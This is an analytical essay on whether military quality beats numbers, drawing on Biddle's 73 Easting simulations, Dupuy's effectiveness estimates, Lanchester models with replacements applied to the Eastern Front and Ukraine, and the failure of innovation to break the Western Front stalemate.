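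Janus gives every crew American standards of skill unless an analyst deliberately introduces an error. The Iraqis in the base case were therefore much better than the real ones, who also shot badly and neglected their vehicles. With both introduced errors removed, the simulated defenders were roughly American-quality soldiers with Iraqi equipment, a level the real Republican Guard could not have reached through any quick fix. This run is still the most interesting one for a question about near-equals, because the two sides have about the same skill but very different weapons.

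This result doesn't quite prove Biddle's point that technology matters little between equally skilled armies. Proving it would require comparing that run with one in which the Iraqis make no mistakes and the Americans have neither thermal sights nor air supremacy, and none of the eight runs combines those conditions. The Americans were attacking a larger force in prepared positions, which normally brings heavy losses even with good weapons. With worse weapons, they might have lost their whole force and destroyed very little of the Iraqi one.

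The result is also sensitive to small modeling choices. When the Army ran its own version, it dug the Iraqi tanks in but left out the ramps, so their turrets were always exposed. Its results looked much more like Biddle's runs with one mistake left in. Leaving out the ramps was enough to turn a disaster into an easy American win. Both sides also keep to their historical movements in all of Biddle's runs, whereas a real commander who had lost a dozen vehicles in a few minutes would probably have stopped and called for artillery.

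Training exercises give some independent support. At the US Army's National Training Center in the Mojave Desert, visiting units with M1A1s fight a resident force that plays the enemy with simulated T-72s, the tank the Republican Guard used. The two sides had fought hundreds of mock battles by the time Biddle wrote, and the resident force almost always won. One armoured task force went there after its victory in Iraq and lost badly. The resident force benefits from fighting on the same ground all year, so its record overstates what skill alone can do. Still, if the M1A1 were good enough to win by itself, the visiting units should have won more often.

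### The 1997 exchange

The journal *International Security* published three critiques of the theory in 1997, and Biddle (1997) answered them point by point in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*.

Daryl Press argued that either the Coalition's skill or its technology would have been enough on its own. As evidence that skill was enough, he cited the battle at the Burqan oil field, where poorly equipped Marines repelled an Iraqi attack without loss. Biddle replied that defenders have often repelled attacks with few losses, and that most of the ground war consisted of attacking prepared positions, which is much harder. The Marines did counterattack at Burqan, but they struck Iraqis who were on the move or still assembling.

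To argue for the importance of technology, Press cited the battle of Wadi al Batin, where Iraqi shells failed to penetrate the M1A1's armour even at very close range. Biddle answered that at least 76 Iraqi T-72s, firing from stationary positions at exposed targets, had scored at most 11 hits. The Iraqis still destroyed four M1A1s by hitting them in the side or rear, where the armour is thinner. Skilled crews look for such shots. A study of American Sherman tanks in the Second World War found that 70 percent of hits by German guns were on the sides or rear. Biddle's argument is clearly stronger on this point.

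Biddle also complained that Press had changed the question. *Victory Misunderstood* asks why Coalition losses were the lowest on record for such an attack, while Press asked only why the war was one-sided. The complaint is fair for the Gulf War, but Press's question should matter more to a state facing a near-equal enemy. Such a state does not need losses as low as one in 3,000, and would be very happy with Israel's result in 1967. Biddle accepts that a gap in skill was enough to produce that result without the technology of 1991.

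Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts proposed an alternative to Biddle's explanation, based on friction and "situation awareness", or knowing where everyone is. Friction is the Prussian theorist Clausewitz's term for the many small things that go wrong in war. They also accused Biddle of building a theory on a simulation of one short battle. Biddle replied that the simulation took up about eight of his article's 40 pages and that the rest relied on other evidence from the war. He found their theory too vague to test. In both of their examples, Khafji and Burqan, the Iraqis surprised the Coalition and lost anyway. This counts against Mahnken and Watts's explanation but isn't conclusive, as Biddle admits, because the Coalition may still have had better situation awareness overall. Situation awareness also seems more like a result of having both skill and technology than a rival explanation.

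Mahnken and Watts, and separately Thomas Keaney, attributed much of the Iraqis' incompetence to bombing. Biddle's best answer is that the Iraqi army had been about as incompetent in its war with Iran in the 1980s, when it faced hardly any threat from the air. Keaney also thought the battle of 73 Easting was unrepresentative, because few Iraqi units had massed on a defensive front like that. According to Biddle, the battle involved about 100 of at least 1,200 armoured vehicles in the Iraqi blocking force, and the Americans' other battles against that force went much the same way. Press, in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, went further than Biddle and found air power "neither sufficient nor necessary" for the victory. That seems too strong if the bombing kept Iraqi crews out of their tanks.

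### The difficulty of testing skill across many wars

In *Military Power*, Biddle extended the theory to land warfare in general, calling it the "modern system". Armies that use this system survive modern firepower by taking cover, spreading out, moving in small groups and coordinating infantry, tanks and artillery. Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz tested the theory in a 2012 article, *What Determines Military Victory? Testing the Modern System*.

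Tests of this kind need data on how well armies fight and why, which are hard to collect for dozens of countries. Relations between soldiers and politicians probably affect how well an army fights, and researchers, including Grauer and Horowitz, have often measured those relations by whether a country has had a recent coup. *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* objects that countries can avoid coups for opposite reasons, and compares the United States with Iraq. American officers accept civilian control, while Saddam Hussein prevented coups by keeping his officers weak and frightened, which tends to leave an army unable to report an attack.

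Broader studies don't settle the matter. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) found that relative military capability predicted victory in wars between states better than wealth or democracy did, but this doesn't show how much of an army's capability lies in its soldiers' skill. According to the Dupuy Institute's summary of *Military Power*, Biddle argues that none of the standard ways of predicting military outcomes is empirically proven, and that forecasts based on force employment have also had a poor record.

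### How large skill gaps between near-equals have been

If armies of similar size and technology always had similar skill, the theory would predict little advantage for either. The historian Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel, tried to measure how much such armies differed in skill. His method compares how well an army did with how well it should have done (Dupuy 1997, *Technology and the Human Factor in War*).

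First, Dupuy estimated each side's theoretical combat power from its numbers and weapons, with allowances for circumstances such as being on the defensive. Next, he scored the actual result by whether each side had accomplished its mission, how much ground it had gained or held, and its casualties. Dividing the actual ratio by the theoretical one gives the combat effectiveness value:

combat effectiveness value = actual power ratio ÷ theoretical power ratio

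Dupuy's worked example is Antietam, a battle of the American Civil War. General McClellan had 89,000 Union troops, and General Lee had 39,000 Confederates on the defensive. After crediting Lee for the defensive position, Dupuy put the Confederates' theoretical power at 0.71 of the Union's. He scored the actual result at 1.16 in Lee's favour, which is 1.63 times the theoretical figure. Since Dupuy believed the soldiers on both sides were equally good, he attributed the whole difference to the generals, and rated Lee a 10 and McClellan a 6.

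The example also illustrates the main criticism of the method, that it rests on judgement. Dupuy counted Antietam as a success for Lee, who held the battlefield, but many people call it a Union victory. Scoring it as a draw would cut the value from 1.63 to 1.41. Effectiveness is whatever the calculation leaves unexplained, which includes luck, tiredness and any mistake in the allowance for defence, so attributing all of it to the generals is another judgement.

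Dupuy's estimates of the German advantage over American and British forces in 1943–44 are usually quoted as 20 to 30 percent. The 1997 article gives an average of about 1.2 for September 1943 to January 1945, meaning that 100 Germans were worth about 120 Allied soldiers with comparable equipment. German units varied in quality, and a few Allied units matched the best of them.

Random errors would mostly cancel out over many engagements, but a consistent error would not. The Germans were on the defensive for most of this period, so if Dupuy's allowance for defence was a fifth too low, that error could produce the whole German advantage.

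The gap on the Eastern Front was much larger. For a German tank corps that attacked through heavy fortifications at Kursk in July 1943, Dupuy's model gives a value of 2.4 against the Soviet defenders. Technology doesn't explain this, because the two sides had nearly equal technology and the Soviets had a slight advantage in the air for most of the battle. An error in the allowance for defence is also less of a worry, because the Germans were attacking and too small an allowance would have made them look worse than they were.

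The simpler casualty figures show a similar pattern. In that corps's offensive, every 100 Germans inflicted 5.15 casualties a day and every 100 Soviets inflicted 1.11, a ratio of about 4.6 to 1. Against the Western Allies, the ratio averaged about 1.5 to 1. Dupuy's rule of thumb is that the casualty ratio is roughly the square of the effectiveness value, much as in Lanchester's square law.

Near-equals can clearly differ a lot in skill. Germany and the Soviet Union were near-equals by any measure available before they fought, and Germany lost the war despite being much more skilled.

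Dupuy's account of the Arab-Israeli wars fits Biddle's theory well, even though Dupuy thought people mattered more than technology. He rated Israel's command of the air in 1967 at least as important as the superior performance of its ground forces. In 1973, Soviet-made air defences largely cancelled that command over the battlefields, and the Arab armies did much better. The Israelis still fought more effectively, but the war ended in a virtual stalemate on both fronts. With the Israeli air force held off, the Arab armies' mistakes on the ground presumably did them less harm. Those armies may also have improved in six years, so the change in the air may not explain all of the difference.

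### What this means for the first premise

The evidence supports the premise that quality yields a better loss-exchange ratio, as long as quality includes skill and the two sides are equal in number. Dupuy's casualty ratios are per soldier, so they make the skilled side look better than the actual exchange of losses does. With a per-soldier advantage of 1.5 to 1, the Germans would have suffered as many casualties as they inflicted against an Allied force one and a half times their size. At Kursk, where their advantage was 4.6 to 1, they could have been outnumbered three to one and still inflicted about 1.5 casualties for each one they suffered.

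Loss ratios like the one at 73 Easting are much harder to get because they depend on how well the enemy fights. Biddle expects better technology to make the results of battles vary more, not to make quick victories normal. Two near-equal armies that make few mistakes should have a costly fight, even if one has better tanks. If one of them fails to post sentries, the result could be closer to that of 1991. In the reruns, that failure alone cut American losses from almost 50 vehicles to 5.

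A government can't choose its enemy's mistakes and will have trouble predicting them from peacetime exercises, but it can train its own troops, which helps them exploit those mistakes and avoid making their own. Biddle therefore advised the United States against cutting training to buy new weapons faster. A less skilled army would waste its better equipment, and would be in serious trouble once an opponent bought the same equipment and learned to use it.

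## How replacement rates decide long wars

Lanchester's basic equations describe two armies that receive no replacements. In a war that lasts for years, many of the soldiers who will fight are still civilians when it starts, and most of the weapons haven't been built. Testing the second premise, that a better loss-exchange ratio outweighs the enemy's numbers and replacements, therefore requires equations that include replacements.

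*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) points out that terms for reinforcements are easy to add to a combat model. *On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare* (Vandenbroucke, 2023) adds them and treats the result as a model of a whole war, in which wartime spending pays for the reinforcements.

### The square law with replacements

Let r_A and r_B be the number of replacements that reach each side's front every day. If both sides aim their fire, then

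dA/dt = r_A − βB

dB/dt = r_B − αA

where α and β are the two sides' kill rates, as before.

For any two replacement rates there is one pair of army sizes at which neither army grows or shrinks. Side A then has r_B/α fighters, just enough to destroy B's replacements as they arrive, and side B has r_A/β. Now measure each army by how far it is above or below that size. The replacements drop out, and the ordinary square law applies to the differences. With starting armies of A₀ and B₀, side A wins if

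√α(A₀ − r_B/α) > √β(B₀ − r_A/β)

or, after moving two terms across,

√α·A₀ + r_A/√β > √β·B₀ + r_B/√α

The left side adds the strength of A's existing army to that of its replacements, and the right side does the same for B. If the two existing armies are equally strong, A wins as long as r_B/r_A is smaller than √(α/β). A fourfold edge in quality therefore offsets only twice as many replacements, and a ninefold edge offsets only three times as many. Vandenbroucke applies this to economies. If each country spends a fixed share of its output on the war, doubling a country's output helps it as much as making its weapons four times as effective.

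Suppose that each of A's fighters destroys 0.04 enemies a day and each of B's destroys 0.01. A starts with 100,000 fighters and B with 200,000. If A sends 1,000 replacements a day and B sends 2,000, both sides of the inequality come to 30,000. The armies shrink towards 50,000 and 100,000 and stay there, with A losing 1,000 a day and B losing 2,000.

If B sends 3,000 a day instead, its total rises to 35,000 and A, the better army, loses. A inflicts slightly more losses than it suffers, 207,000 against 193,000, but runs out of fighters after about 93 days. B then has an army of 273,000, larger than the one it started with. A would have needed a kill rate about a third higher to break even.

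These numbers only illustrate the inequality and are not a fitted model of any war.

### The linear law with replacements

Quality counts for more if losses follow the linear law. The equations become

dA/dt = r_A − βAB

dB/dt = r_B − αAB

If we multiply the first equation by α and the second by β and subtract, the fighting terms cancel, so the margin αA − βB changes by the same amount, αr_A − βr_B, every day. In a long war, A wins if αr_A is greater than βr_B, and the armies' starting sizes affect only how long that takes. A fourfold edge now offsets four times as many replacements, so the army that lost with 1,000 replacements a day against 3,000 would win.

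Under the square law, the side that is ahead loses fewer fighters each day, so its lead grows faster and faster. Under the linear law, the lead grows at a steady rate, which gives the side that is behind more time to recruit.

Both versions assume that replacements arrive at a fixed rate. Bellany (1999), in *Modelling War*, assumes instead that each country can support an army up to some ceiling and sends replacements faster the further its army falls below it, which partly offsets its losses. From early casualties on the Western Front in the First World War, he estimates that each soldier permanently removed about 0.32 enemies a year, and that each side could fill about 45 percent of the gap below its ceiling in a year. By those figures, 100 extra soldiers on one side leave the enemy's army about 71 smaller, which in turn leaves the first army about 50 larger, and the effects keep shrinking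 until the front is stable again.

In Bellany's equations, if both sides have equal ceilings, one side would have to raise its kill rate by about 40 percent to wear the other's army down to nothing. A smaller improvement shrinks the enemy army but doesn't end the war. The estimates are rough, since Bellany had to assume that both sides fought equally well. But army sizes did level off, as the model predicts, in five major wars from the American Civil War to Vietnam.

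### The Eastern Front

The war between Germany and the Soviet Union is the obvious test, because the more skilled army lost slowly. According to Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, the two economies were about the same size before the war, though the Soviet Union had more than twice as many people and was much poorer per person. After Germany failed to win in 1941, each side had to keep replacing the soldiers it lost.

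*strength and loss data eastern front* (2011) lists killed, wounded and missing by quarter, with Soviet losses taken from the Russian military historian Grigori Krivosheev. Glantz (2001), in *The Soviet-German War 1941-1945*, gives the strength of both armies at intervals. Adding an army's losses between two dates to the change in its strength gives a rough estimate of how many soldiers arrived at the front in that period.

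| Period | Soviet losses | German losses | Soviet losses per German loss | Soviet arrivals | German arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1941–June 1942 | 7.5 million | 1.3 million | 5.6 | 10.1 million | 0.9 million |
| July 1942–June 1943 | 6.0 million | 1.2 million | 5.1 | 7.4 million | 2.0 million |
| July 1943–June 1944 | 7.5 million | 1.7 million | 4.4 | 7.2 million | 0.7 million |
| July–December 1944 | 2.9 million | 1.2 million | 2.4 | 3.0 million | 0.9 million |

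In the three years to mid-1944, the Germans inflicted about five losses for each one they suffered, but the Soviets sent nearly seven soldiers to the front for each one the Germans sent. Germany's edge in quality was too small to offset that shortage under either the linear law or the square law. Under the linear law, a 5 to 1 loss ratio means a fivefold edge in quality, which can offset at most a 5 to 1 shortage of replacements. Under the square law, the same losses imply an edge of about nine, because the Germans inflicted them with fewer soldiers, but an edge in quality offsets a shortage only as large as its square root, in this case about 3 to 1.

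This comparison is partly a matter of arithmetic, since an army that grows while its enemy shrinks must have received more replacements relative to its losses, but the size of the gap is more interesting. If the Germans had inflicted 18 percent more losses over those three years and Soviet arrivals had stayed the same, the Red Army would not have grown.

The arrival figures are also rough. They count soldiers returning from hospital as new, and the first Soviet figure includes troops already serving elsewhere in June 1941. The loss figures leave out Germany's allies, who by Glantz's figures lost about 1.7 million dead, missing and captured. Sokolov (2023), in *The Losses of the Red Army During the Great Patriotic War, 1941–1945*, considers the basic Soviet data unreliable, and Glantz thinks the true total was closer to 35 million casualties than to the official figure of about 29 million.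 Higher Soviet losses would mean that the Germans fought even better than the table suggests, but also that the Soviet Union replaced even more people, so they don't help the case for quality.

By Glantz's figures, the Axis had the larger force on the Eastern Front in June 1941, and three years later the Soviets still outnumbered it by less than 2 to 1. War on the Rocks rejects the claim, sometimes made in popular histories, that the Red Army outnumbered the Germans by ten or twenty to one. The Soviets' advantage was that they had more soldiers to send after a disaster. In 1941 the Red Army lost the equivalent of 229 divisions and raised 821. Dupuy attributes the German halt in the south at Kursk two years later mainly to a fresh Soviet army group held in reserve. The Germans had no comparable reserve.

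The Soviet Union built more tanks than Germany every year from 1941 to 1944. In 1941 it built 6,400 and Germany built 3,800, according to the History Learning Site. In 1942 it built 24,700 and Germany built 6,300. Germany later narrowed the gap, building about 12,000 tanks to the Soviet Union's 24,000 in 1943, and 19,000 to its 29,000 in 1944.

The Soviet Union had its fourfold lead in 1942 even though its economy was much smaller than Germany's. Harrison attributes this to the speed of mobilisation. Between 1940 and 1942 the Soviet government moved 44 percent of national output from civilian to military use, while Germany's largest shift in any two years was 29 percent. Harrison (2000) adds that Soviet industry produced more of its weapons early in the war than German industry did, though he doesn't think either the volume or the timing was decisive on its own. Two countries that look equal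 in peacetime can evidently have very different replacement rates.

However, the Soviet Union received American and British aid, and from 1943 Germany kept more than a third of its forces away from the Eastern Front. Harrison calls the balance in the east narrow until 1945, and Germany might have won if it had faced no other enemies.

### Losing the trained soldiers

Much of an army's quality lies in its people, whom the enemy can kill. By the end of 1941, nearly 27,000 German officers were dead, wounded or missing on the Eastern Front. Their replacements had to learn the job faster and with fewer veterans to teach them.

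The loss figures are consistent with this. The Germans inflicted 5.3 losses for each of their own in 1941, 6.3 in 1942, 4.5 in 1943 and 2.9 in 1944. Glantz writes that German training and effectiveness declined steadily after Kursk, while the Red Army's commanders and troops became more sophisticated.

The ratio fell not only because German soldiers got worse. In 1941 the Germans encircled whole Soviet armies, and about 69 percent of the Red Army's casualties were killed, missing or captured. By 1944 that share was 22 percent. In the summer of 1944 the Soviets were destroying whole German formations, and the ratio for that quarter dropped to 2.0. Soviet learning and German decline both lower the ratio, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

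Even a modest decline in effectiveness can make the better army lose. In the balanced version of the invented war, both sides scored 30,000. If A's replacements were less well trained and its kill rate were a quarter lower from the start, A would still be three times as effective per fighter as B. But A's score would fall to about 27,300 and B's would rise to about 31,500, so A would lose.

An army that relies on quality has to choose between sending recruits to the front early, which lowers its quality, and training them fully, which leaves gaps there. An army that relies on numbers faces the same choice, but sending recruits early does it less harm.

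### How long a country will accept losses

A country may stop fighting long before it runs out of replacements. Japan's leaders in 1941 knew that they could not match American production, and hoped that early losses would persuade the United States to make peace. Vandenbroucke argues that they overlooked how greater production would also reduce American losses. Under the square law, more American ships would sink Japanese ships sooner, so fewer American ships would be lost. Americans would therefore take longer to tire of the war, whatever the limit of their patience might be.

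Vandenbroucke's model closely reproduces the shipping losses of both navies, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because he had no monthly record of Japanese shipbuilding and chose a replacement rate that made the Japanese fleet disappear at the end of the war. He also let the kill rates change late in 1944, when Japan's jumps from 1.3 to 29.3 percent a month. Much of that jump probably comes from land-based aircraft and suicide attacks. The model counts only ships, so the losses they caused count toward the kill rate of the few ships Japan had left. The model also gives the United States the higher kill rate for most of the war, so the Pacific war can't show whether numbers beat quality, because the United States had the advantage in both.

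### Replacements in Ukraine

Russia's war in Ukraine has also become a contest of replacements. Ukraine's General Staff said that a little over 400,000 Russian soldiers were killed or wounded in 2025, and Russian officials said that a little over 400,000 people signed military contracts that year. If both figures are about right, new recruits roughly replaced Russia's losses, and returning soldiers who had recovered from wounds brought the total somewhat above them. Both governments have a reason to exaggerate their figures. Ukraine publishes much less about its own losses, so outsiders can't calculate a reliable loss-exchange ratio.

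Drone production has grown much faster than either army. *The Evolution of Airpower*, by the American research organisation CSIS, cites a Ukrainian claim that the country can make 2.5 million drones a year. In the more recent *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), James Lacey of the Marine Corps War College writes that Ukraine makes eight million a year and aims to double that within a year.

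These drones partly fit both terms of the equations. They arrive at the front every day, like replacements, and a larger supply also raises the number of enemies each soldier can destroy. A country short of recruits can make up part of the shortage with drones if enough of them get through the enemy's jamming, but it still needs people to operate them and hold the ground.

### Attacking factories, ships and railways

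A better force would surely consider stopping the enemy's replacements before they reach the front, but the equations leave this option out. Vandenbroucke assumes that neither side damages the other's economy, whereas the historian Phillips O'Brien thinks such damage largely decided the Second World War. O'Brien's 2015 book *How the War Was Won* opens with the line "There were no decisive battles in World War II" and argues that Allied air and sea power won by destroying German and Japanese equipment in factories and in transit, before it could be used in battle.

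With Bellany's figures for the Western Front, cutting the enemy's rate of resupply by about 29 percent does as much as raising one's own kill rate by 40 percent. Bellany thinks a stalemate makes attacks on resupply easier, because a side with a stable front can spare forces to attack the enemy's rear. His examples of short wars include the Falklands in 1982, where distance and the British navy limited Argentine resupply, and the Gulf War, where an embargo and bombing had weakened Iraqi resupply before the ground attack.

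Blockade has a good record in the Second World War. Harrison blames the failure of Italian and Japanese mobilisation largely on the loss of imports, especially coal, oil and other war materials. The effect of bombing is harder to judge. The History Learning Site notes that German industrial output peaked when the bombing was close to its height, and Harrison dates Germany's economic collapse to 1945, when armies were also invading from both sides. Rising output doesn't show that the bombing failed, because Germany might have produced far more without it, and the fighters and guns that defended German cities were not at the front.

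The Allies could sustain their campaign against production and supply because they had the larger economies. By Harrison's figures, the Allied great powers had at least twice the combined output of the Axis powers throughout the war, and 3.3 times as much in 1944. Germany tried to attack production and supply too. Its submarines attacked Allied shipping but failed to cut it off. Its army overran much of the Soviet Union's heavy industry and farmland, damage that Glantz compares to the United States losing everything from the east coast to beyond the Mississippi. No bomber force of the period could have done as much damage to Soviet industry, yet Soviet tank output almost quadrupled the following year, partly because the Soviets had moved factories east.

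Near-equals also have trouble reaching each other's factories. CSIS finds that neither Russia nor Ukraine has achieved air superiority, because neither can destroy the other's air defences. Russia fired more than 11,000 missiles, drones and other airborne weapons at Ukraine between September 2022 and October 2024, but Ukrainian drone production kept growing. Israel won control of the air over Iran in June 2025, which CSIS attributes to technology, training, tactics, spying and surprise. A better military can therefore reach an enemy's rear, but CSIS expects a war between two equally capable sides to look more like the one in Ukraine.

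### What quality costs in replacements

The second premise holds only under certain conditions, and the Eastern Front makes them look harder to meet than they usually would be. Few near-equals can send seven soldiers for every one their opponent sends. Against an enemy that can send 50% more soldiers, the largest advantages Dupuy estimated for real armies would be enough under either law.

The harder condition to meet is that higher quality must make up for any replacements lost by paying for it. Suppose two countries spend the same amount, but one spends twice as much on training and equipping each soldier and so can afford only half as many replacements. To win, its soldiers must be more than twice as effective under the linear law, or more than four times as effective under the square law, and the replacements must be as good as the original army. Expensive weapons and long training often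 don't meet this condition. Better tactics meet it more easily if recruits can learn them quickly, and so does better command, because a good plan doesn't require more soldiers than a bad one.

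## Why innovation did not break the Western Front stalemate

Between the end of 1914 and the spring of 1918, the front line in France and Belgium moved very little, even though the armies changed almost everything about how they fought. Germany, France and Britain each learned to overrun the enemy's trenches, but for more than three years none of them could turn this into a decisive victory. The front is a good test of the third premise, that the fighting is decided before the enemy copies or counters an advantage. It also tests the broader form of the second premise, that a better army can break up the enemy's forces before replacements matter.

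### Breaking in and breaking through

*Collections: No Man's Land, Part I* (Devereaux, 2021) argues that attackers who prepared properly usually captured the first trenches, which was known as breaking in. Almost nobody managed to break through, which meant getting past the whole trench system into open country where an army could manoeuvre again. Machine guns did mow down attackers before they got near the enemy, as in the popular picture of trench warfare, but the historian Bret Devereaux thinks this was not the main problem.

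In a typical attack in 1916, the attacker's artillery shelled the enemy's guns, barbed wire and trenches for hours or days. The shelling killed some of the machine gunners, but its main use was to keep the rest in their deep dugouts. When it moved on, the gunners ran up to their weapons while the attacking infantry ran for the trench, and whichever side got there first slaughtered the other. With enough shells, the attackers often won this race, and in the first few days of a battle the two sides' casualties were commonly about even.

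The attackers' position got worse once they had captured a trench. The troops were tired and disorganised, and the next enemy line was often out of range of most of their guns. The heavy guns weighed several tons and were hard to move over ground cratered by their own shells. Reinforcements had to walk over the same ground under fire. The generals often didn't know how far the attack had got, because their telephone and telegraph lines stopped at the old front trench. Soldiers could unroll new wire as they advanced, but Devereaux's *Collections: No Man's Land, Part II* explains that the barrage accompanying a counter-attack was bound to cut it. Radios were expensive, unreliable and easy to overhear.

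The defenders' telephone lines still worked, and most of their artillery was too far back for the attackers to hit. Their reserves came by train and then walked up through communication trenches. *Warfare 1914-1918*, an article by the historian William Philpott in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, describes attackers advancing at less than walking pace while the defenders' reserves travelled at railway speed.

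A hypothetical example shows why a stronger opening attack didn't break the stalemate. Suppose ten divisions attack four. The attacker can move one fresh division a day across the broken ground, while the defender can bring up two a day by train. Ignoring losses, the attacker's lead of six divisions is gone after six days. A new weapon worth four extra divisions on the first day would make the lead last ten days, which still isn't enough if open country is two weeks away. The attacker needed to move reserves faster, and most wartime innovations didn't help with that. Heavier shelling slowed the reserves down by tearing up the ground they had to cross.

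### Bombardment, gas and the moving barrage

The French first tried the obvious remedy, more artillery. Their offensive in Champagne in February and March 1915 gained three kilometres at most. It caused more than 200,000 French casualties and 80,000 German ones, according to the historian Jonathan Krause in another article for 1914-1918-online. In May they attacked in Artois after a four-day bombardment with nearly 1,400 guns. Two divisions advanced 4.5 kilometres on the first day. One of them, the Moroccan Division, got onto Vimy Ridge ahead of its neighbours, and the Germans attacked it from three sides and pushed it back.

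Both sides responded to heavy shelling with defence in depth. They held the front trench thinly, expecting to lose it, and built a stronger line behind it. The reserves waited in a third line, beyond the range of most enemy guns. On the Somme in 1916 the British bombarded for seven days, but their commander, Douglas Haig, spread the shells too thinly because he wanted to take several lines at once. On 1 July the British army suffered 56,882 casualties, including 19,240 dead. The French attacked to the south on the same day, took all their objectives and had 1,590 casualties. The battle went on into the winter, and Krause puts the total at about 600,000 casualties on each side, while Devereaux gives 620,000 Allied and 445,000 German. Twice during the battle, French troops got through the last German trench and briefly had nothing in front of them. Philpott thinks the gaps were too narrow to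 use even if reserves had arrived in time.

Germany introduced poison gas at Ypres on 22 April 1915. The Allied line collapsed where the chlorine was thickest. The German commanders had treated the attack as a trial and had no plan to exploit a gap, so the Allies recovered and the Germans gained only a little ground of no strategic importance. The French were firing gas shells by June, and the British released chlorine in September. Gas masks improved as the gases did. Germany's advantage of surprise lasted about one afternoon, and even a well-planned attack would soon have run into the usual trouble with reserves.

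The creeping barrage was a more lasting improvement. Shellfire moved forward on a timetable and the infantry walked close behind it, so German machine gunners had little time to come up from their dugouts. The Germans responded with a more elastic defence, giving ground at first and counter-attacking once the enemy infantry had advanced beyond its artillery support. Early in 1917 they also withdrew to the Hindenburg Line, a shorter position fortified with concrete bunkers, which took fewer troops to hold.

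The French commander Robert Nivelle attacked anyway on 16 April. He had talked freely about the plan with British and French politicians, and the Germans had pulled back and brought in reinforcements. He had promised to stop after 48 hours if the attack failed, but he kept going for nine days and lost 134,000 troops. Unrest then spread through 121 French infantry regiments. Many of their soldiers would defend their trenches but refused to join any more badly planned attacks.

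The Allies responded to elastic defence by limiting their objectives. In a "bite and hold" operation, the infantry took only as much ground as its artillery could cover, and then stopped. This worked at Messines in June 1917, after the British had exploded 19 mines under the German positions, and at Malmaison in October, where the French took a whole ridge within days. But freeing northern France this way would be slow, and commanders were repeatedly tempted to try for larger gains. For the Third Battle of Ypres that summer, General Plumer recommended an advance of just over 1.5 kilometres, but General Gough planned for nine or ten, which spread the artillery more thinly. The battle dragged on until November, with roughly equal losses on both sides.

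### Tanks before 1918

Tanks could flatten barbed wire and resist machine guns, and they removed the need for a long bombardment that would tear up the ground. But the early ones were unreliable. The British first used tanks on the Somme on 15 September 1916, with 49 machines, and by the next day only three still worked, mostly because of breakdowns.

The Germans discovered at Bullecourt in April 1917 that armour-piercing bullets could go through the early tanks. By June the British had a model with thicker armour. That November, at Cambrai, the British used 437 tanks together and advanced up to eight kilometres, a huge distance by the standards of the front. They also lost 180 tanks on the first day, many to ordinary field guns that fired straight at them. Ten days later the Germans counter-attacked with a short, violent bombardment and infantry who slipped past strongpoints, and they retook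 much of the ground.

Better crews and thicker armor would not have turned Cambrai into a breakthrough. Even the French Renault FT, which Devereaux considers the most successful tank of the war, had a top speed of 4.3 miles per hour and a range of 37 miles. Such a tank could help infantry break into the German lines, but it could not reach open country before German reinforcements arrived by train.

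### March 1918: the largest advance since 1914

In the spring of 1918 Germany had its best chance to win in the west. Russia had left the war, which freed German troops to fight in France, and the Americans had not yet arrived in large numbers. The German army had worked out a very effective method of attack. A short "hurricane" bombardment, with a lot of gas, stunned the defenders and disrupted the roads and guns behind them without wrecking the ground. Specially trained assault troops then went forward in small groups, bypassing strongpoints and leaving them for the infantry that followed. The French had been experimenting with similar infantry tactics since 1915, but the Germans used them on a much greater scale.

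General Erich Ludendorff launched the first of five offensives on 21 March. He meant to separate the British from the French and drive the British north into the sea. The British line gave way, and the Germans made by far the largest advance by either side on the Western Front since 1914. Philippe Pétain, now the French commander, rushed troops north but privately told a subordinate to fall back on Paris if the Germans seemed likely to win.

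The Germans got through the British trench system in places, which counts as a breakthrough by some definitions, but Devereaux calls it a shove because they never reached undefended country. Their lead troops had to advance on foot, away from their railways, while the Allies brought up reserves by train. The advance left the Germans with a bulge in the line that was hard to supply and took more troops to hold than the old front had. The later offensives had similar results. By June, on the river Matz, the French could withstand the initial attack and counterattack in force.

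Ludendorff attacked five times in several directions, and Philpott says that Allied reserves arriving by rail contained every offensive. Krause puts much of the blame for their failure on Ludendorff, who stopped pushing towards the sea and attacked wherever the Allies seemed weakest, which took his army into an area with too few railways. That was bad judgement, and a better general might have done more damage, but it seems unlikely that all five offensives failed because he picked the wrong direction.

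By Devereaux's figures, the Germans suffered 688,341 casualties and inflicted 863,374 over the whole spring of 1918. The loss-exchange ratio was about 1.25 in their favour, which is impressive for an attacking army. But the difference was about 175,000 casualties, while about two million American soldiers arrived in France that year.

### Amiens: 430 tanks on Thursday, 38 on Sunday

The Allies struck back on the Marne in July, and on 8 August the British, Canadians and Australians attacked at Amiens with the French on their right. They kept the preparations secret, moved troops only at night and sent fake radio messages from other parts of the front. They attacked without a preliminary bombardment. Calgary Highlanders' *Amiens* points out that the Germans there had only captured the area that spring and hadn't had time to build concrete defences or deep trenches.

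The attackers advanced eight miles on the first day. *August 8-11, 1918* reports that the 37,000 German defenders lost 400 guns and suffered 27,000 casualties, including 12,000 prisoners. The Australians and Canadians, who led the attack, had 6,500 casualties. The ratio of about 4 to 1 slightly overstates the Allies' success because it leaves out the British and French troops on either side, but few attacks of the war had gone so well.

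The number of tanks in action at Amiens fell from 430 on 8 August 1918 to 38 on 11 August, according to Blaber's *Tanks in the 'Hundred Days' 1918* (2015). The Tank Museum's *The Battle of Amiens* lists about 145 fighting on 9 August and 85 available on 10 August.

German guns caused only part of this. The Tank Corps counted 193 tanks as knocked out during the battle but handed over 480 for salvage, because many had broken down or got stuck. Officers estimated that a heavy tank could fight for about three days before it needed an overhaul. The crews wore out even faster. The newest tanks drew in their own exhaust fumes, and after about eight hours in the heat and carbon monoxide a crew needed two days' rest.

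Most of the damage was temporary. A week after the battle, 738 British tanks in France were officially fit to fight, although 250 of them were an obsolete model the army had already withdrawn once. Blaber suspects that the Tank Corps held back tanks and crews for the campaign it expected in 1919. By November the training schools had 205 tanks, nearly as many as the 240 with the fighting brigades. So the Allies could have sent more tanks to the front, but not in time to keep the attack at Amiens moving.

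German anti-tank defence also improved. From late August the Germans placed more field guns forward to wait for tanks, and the share of tanks knocked out rose from around 25 percent in August to around 40 percent in September. The share rose partly because the British sent tanks forward in small groups, often with infantry who had never trained with them.

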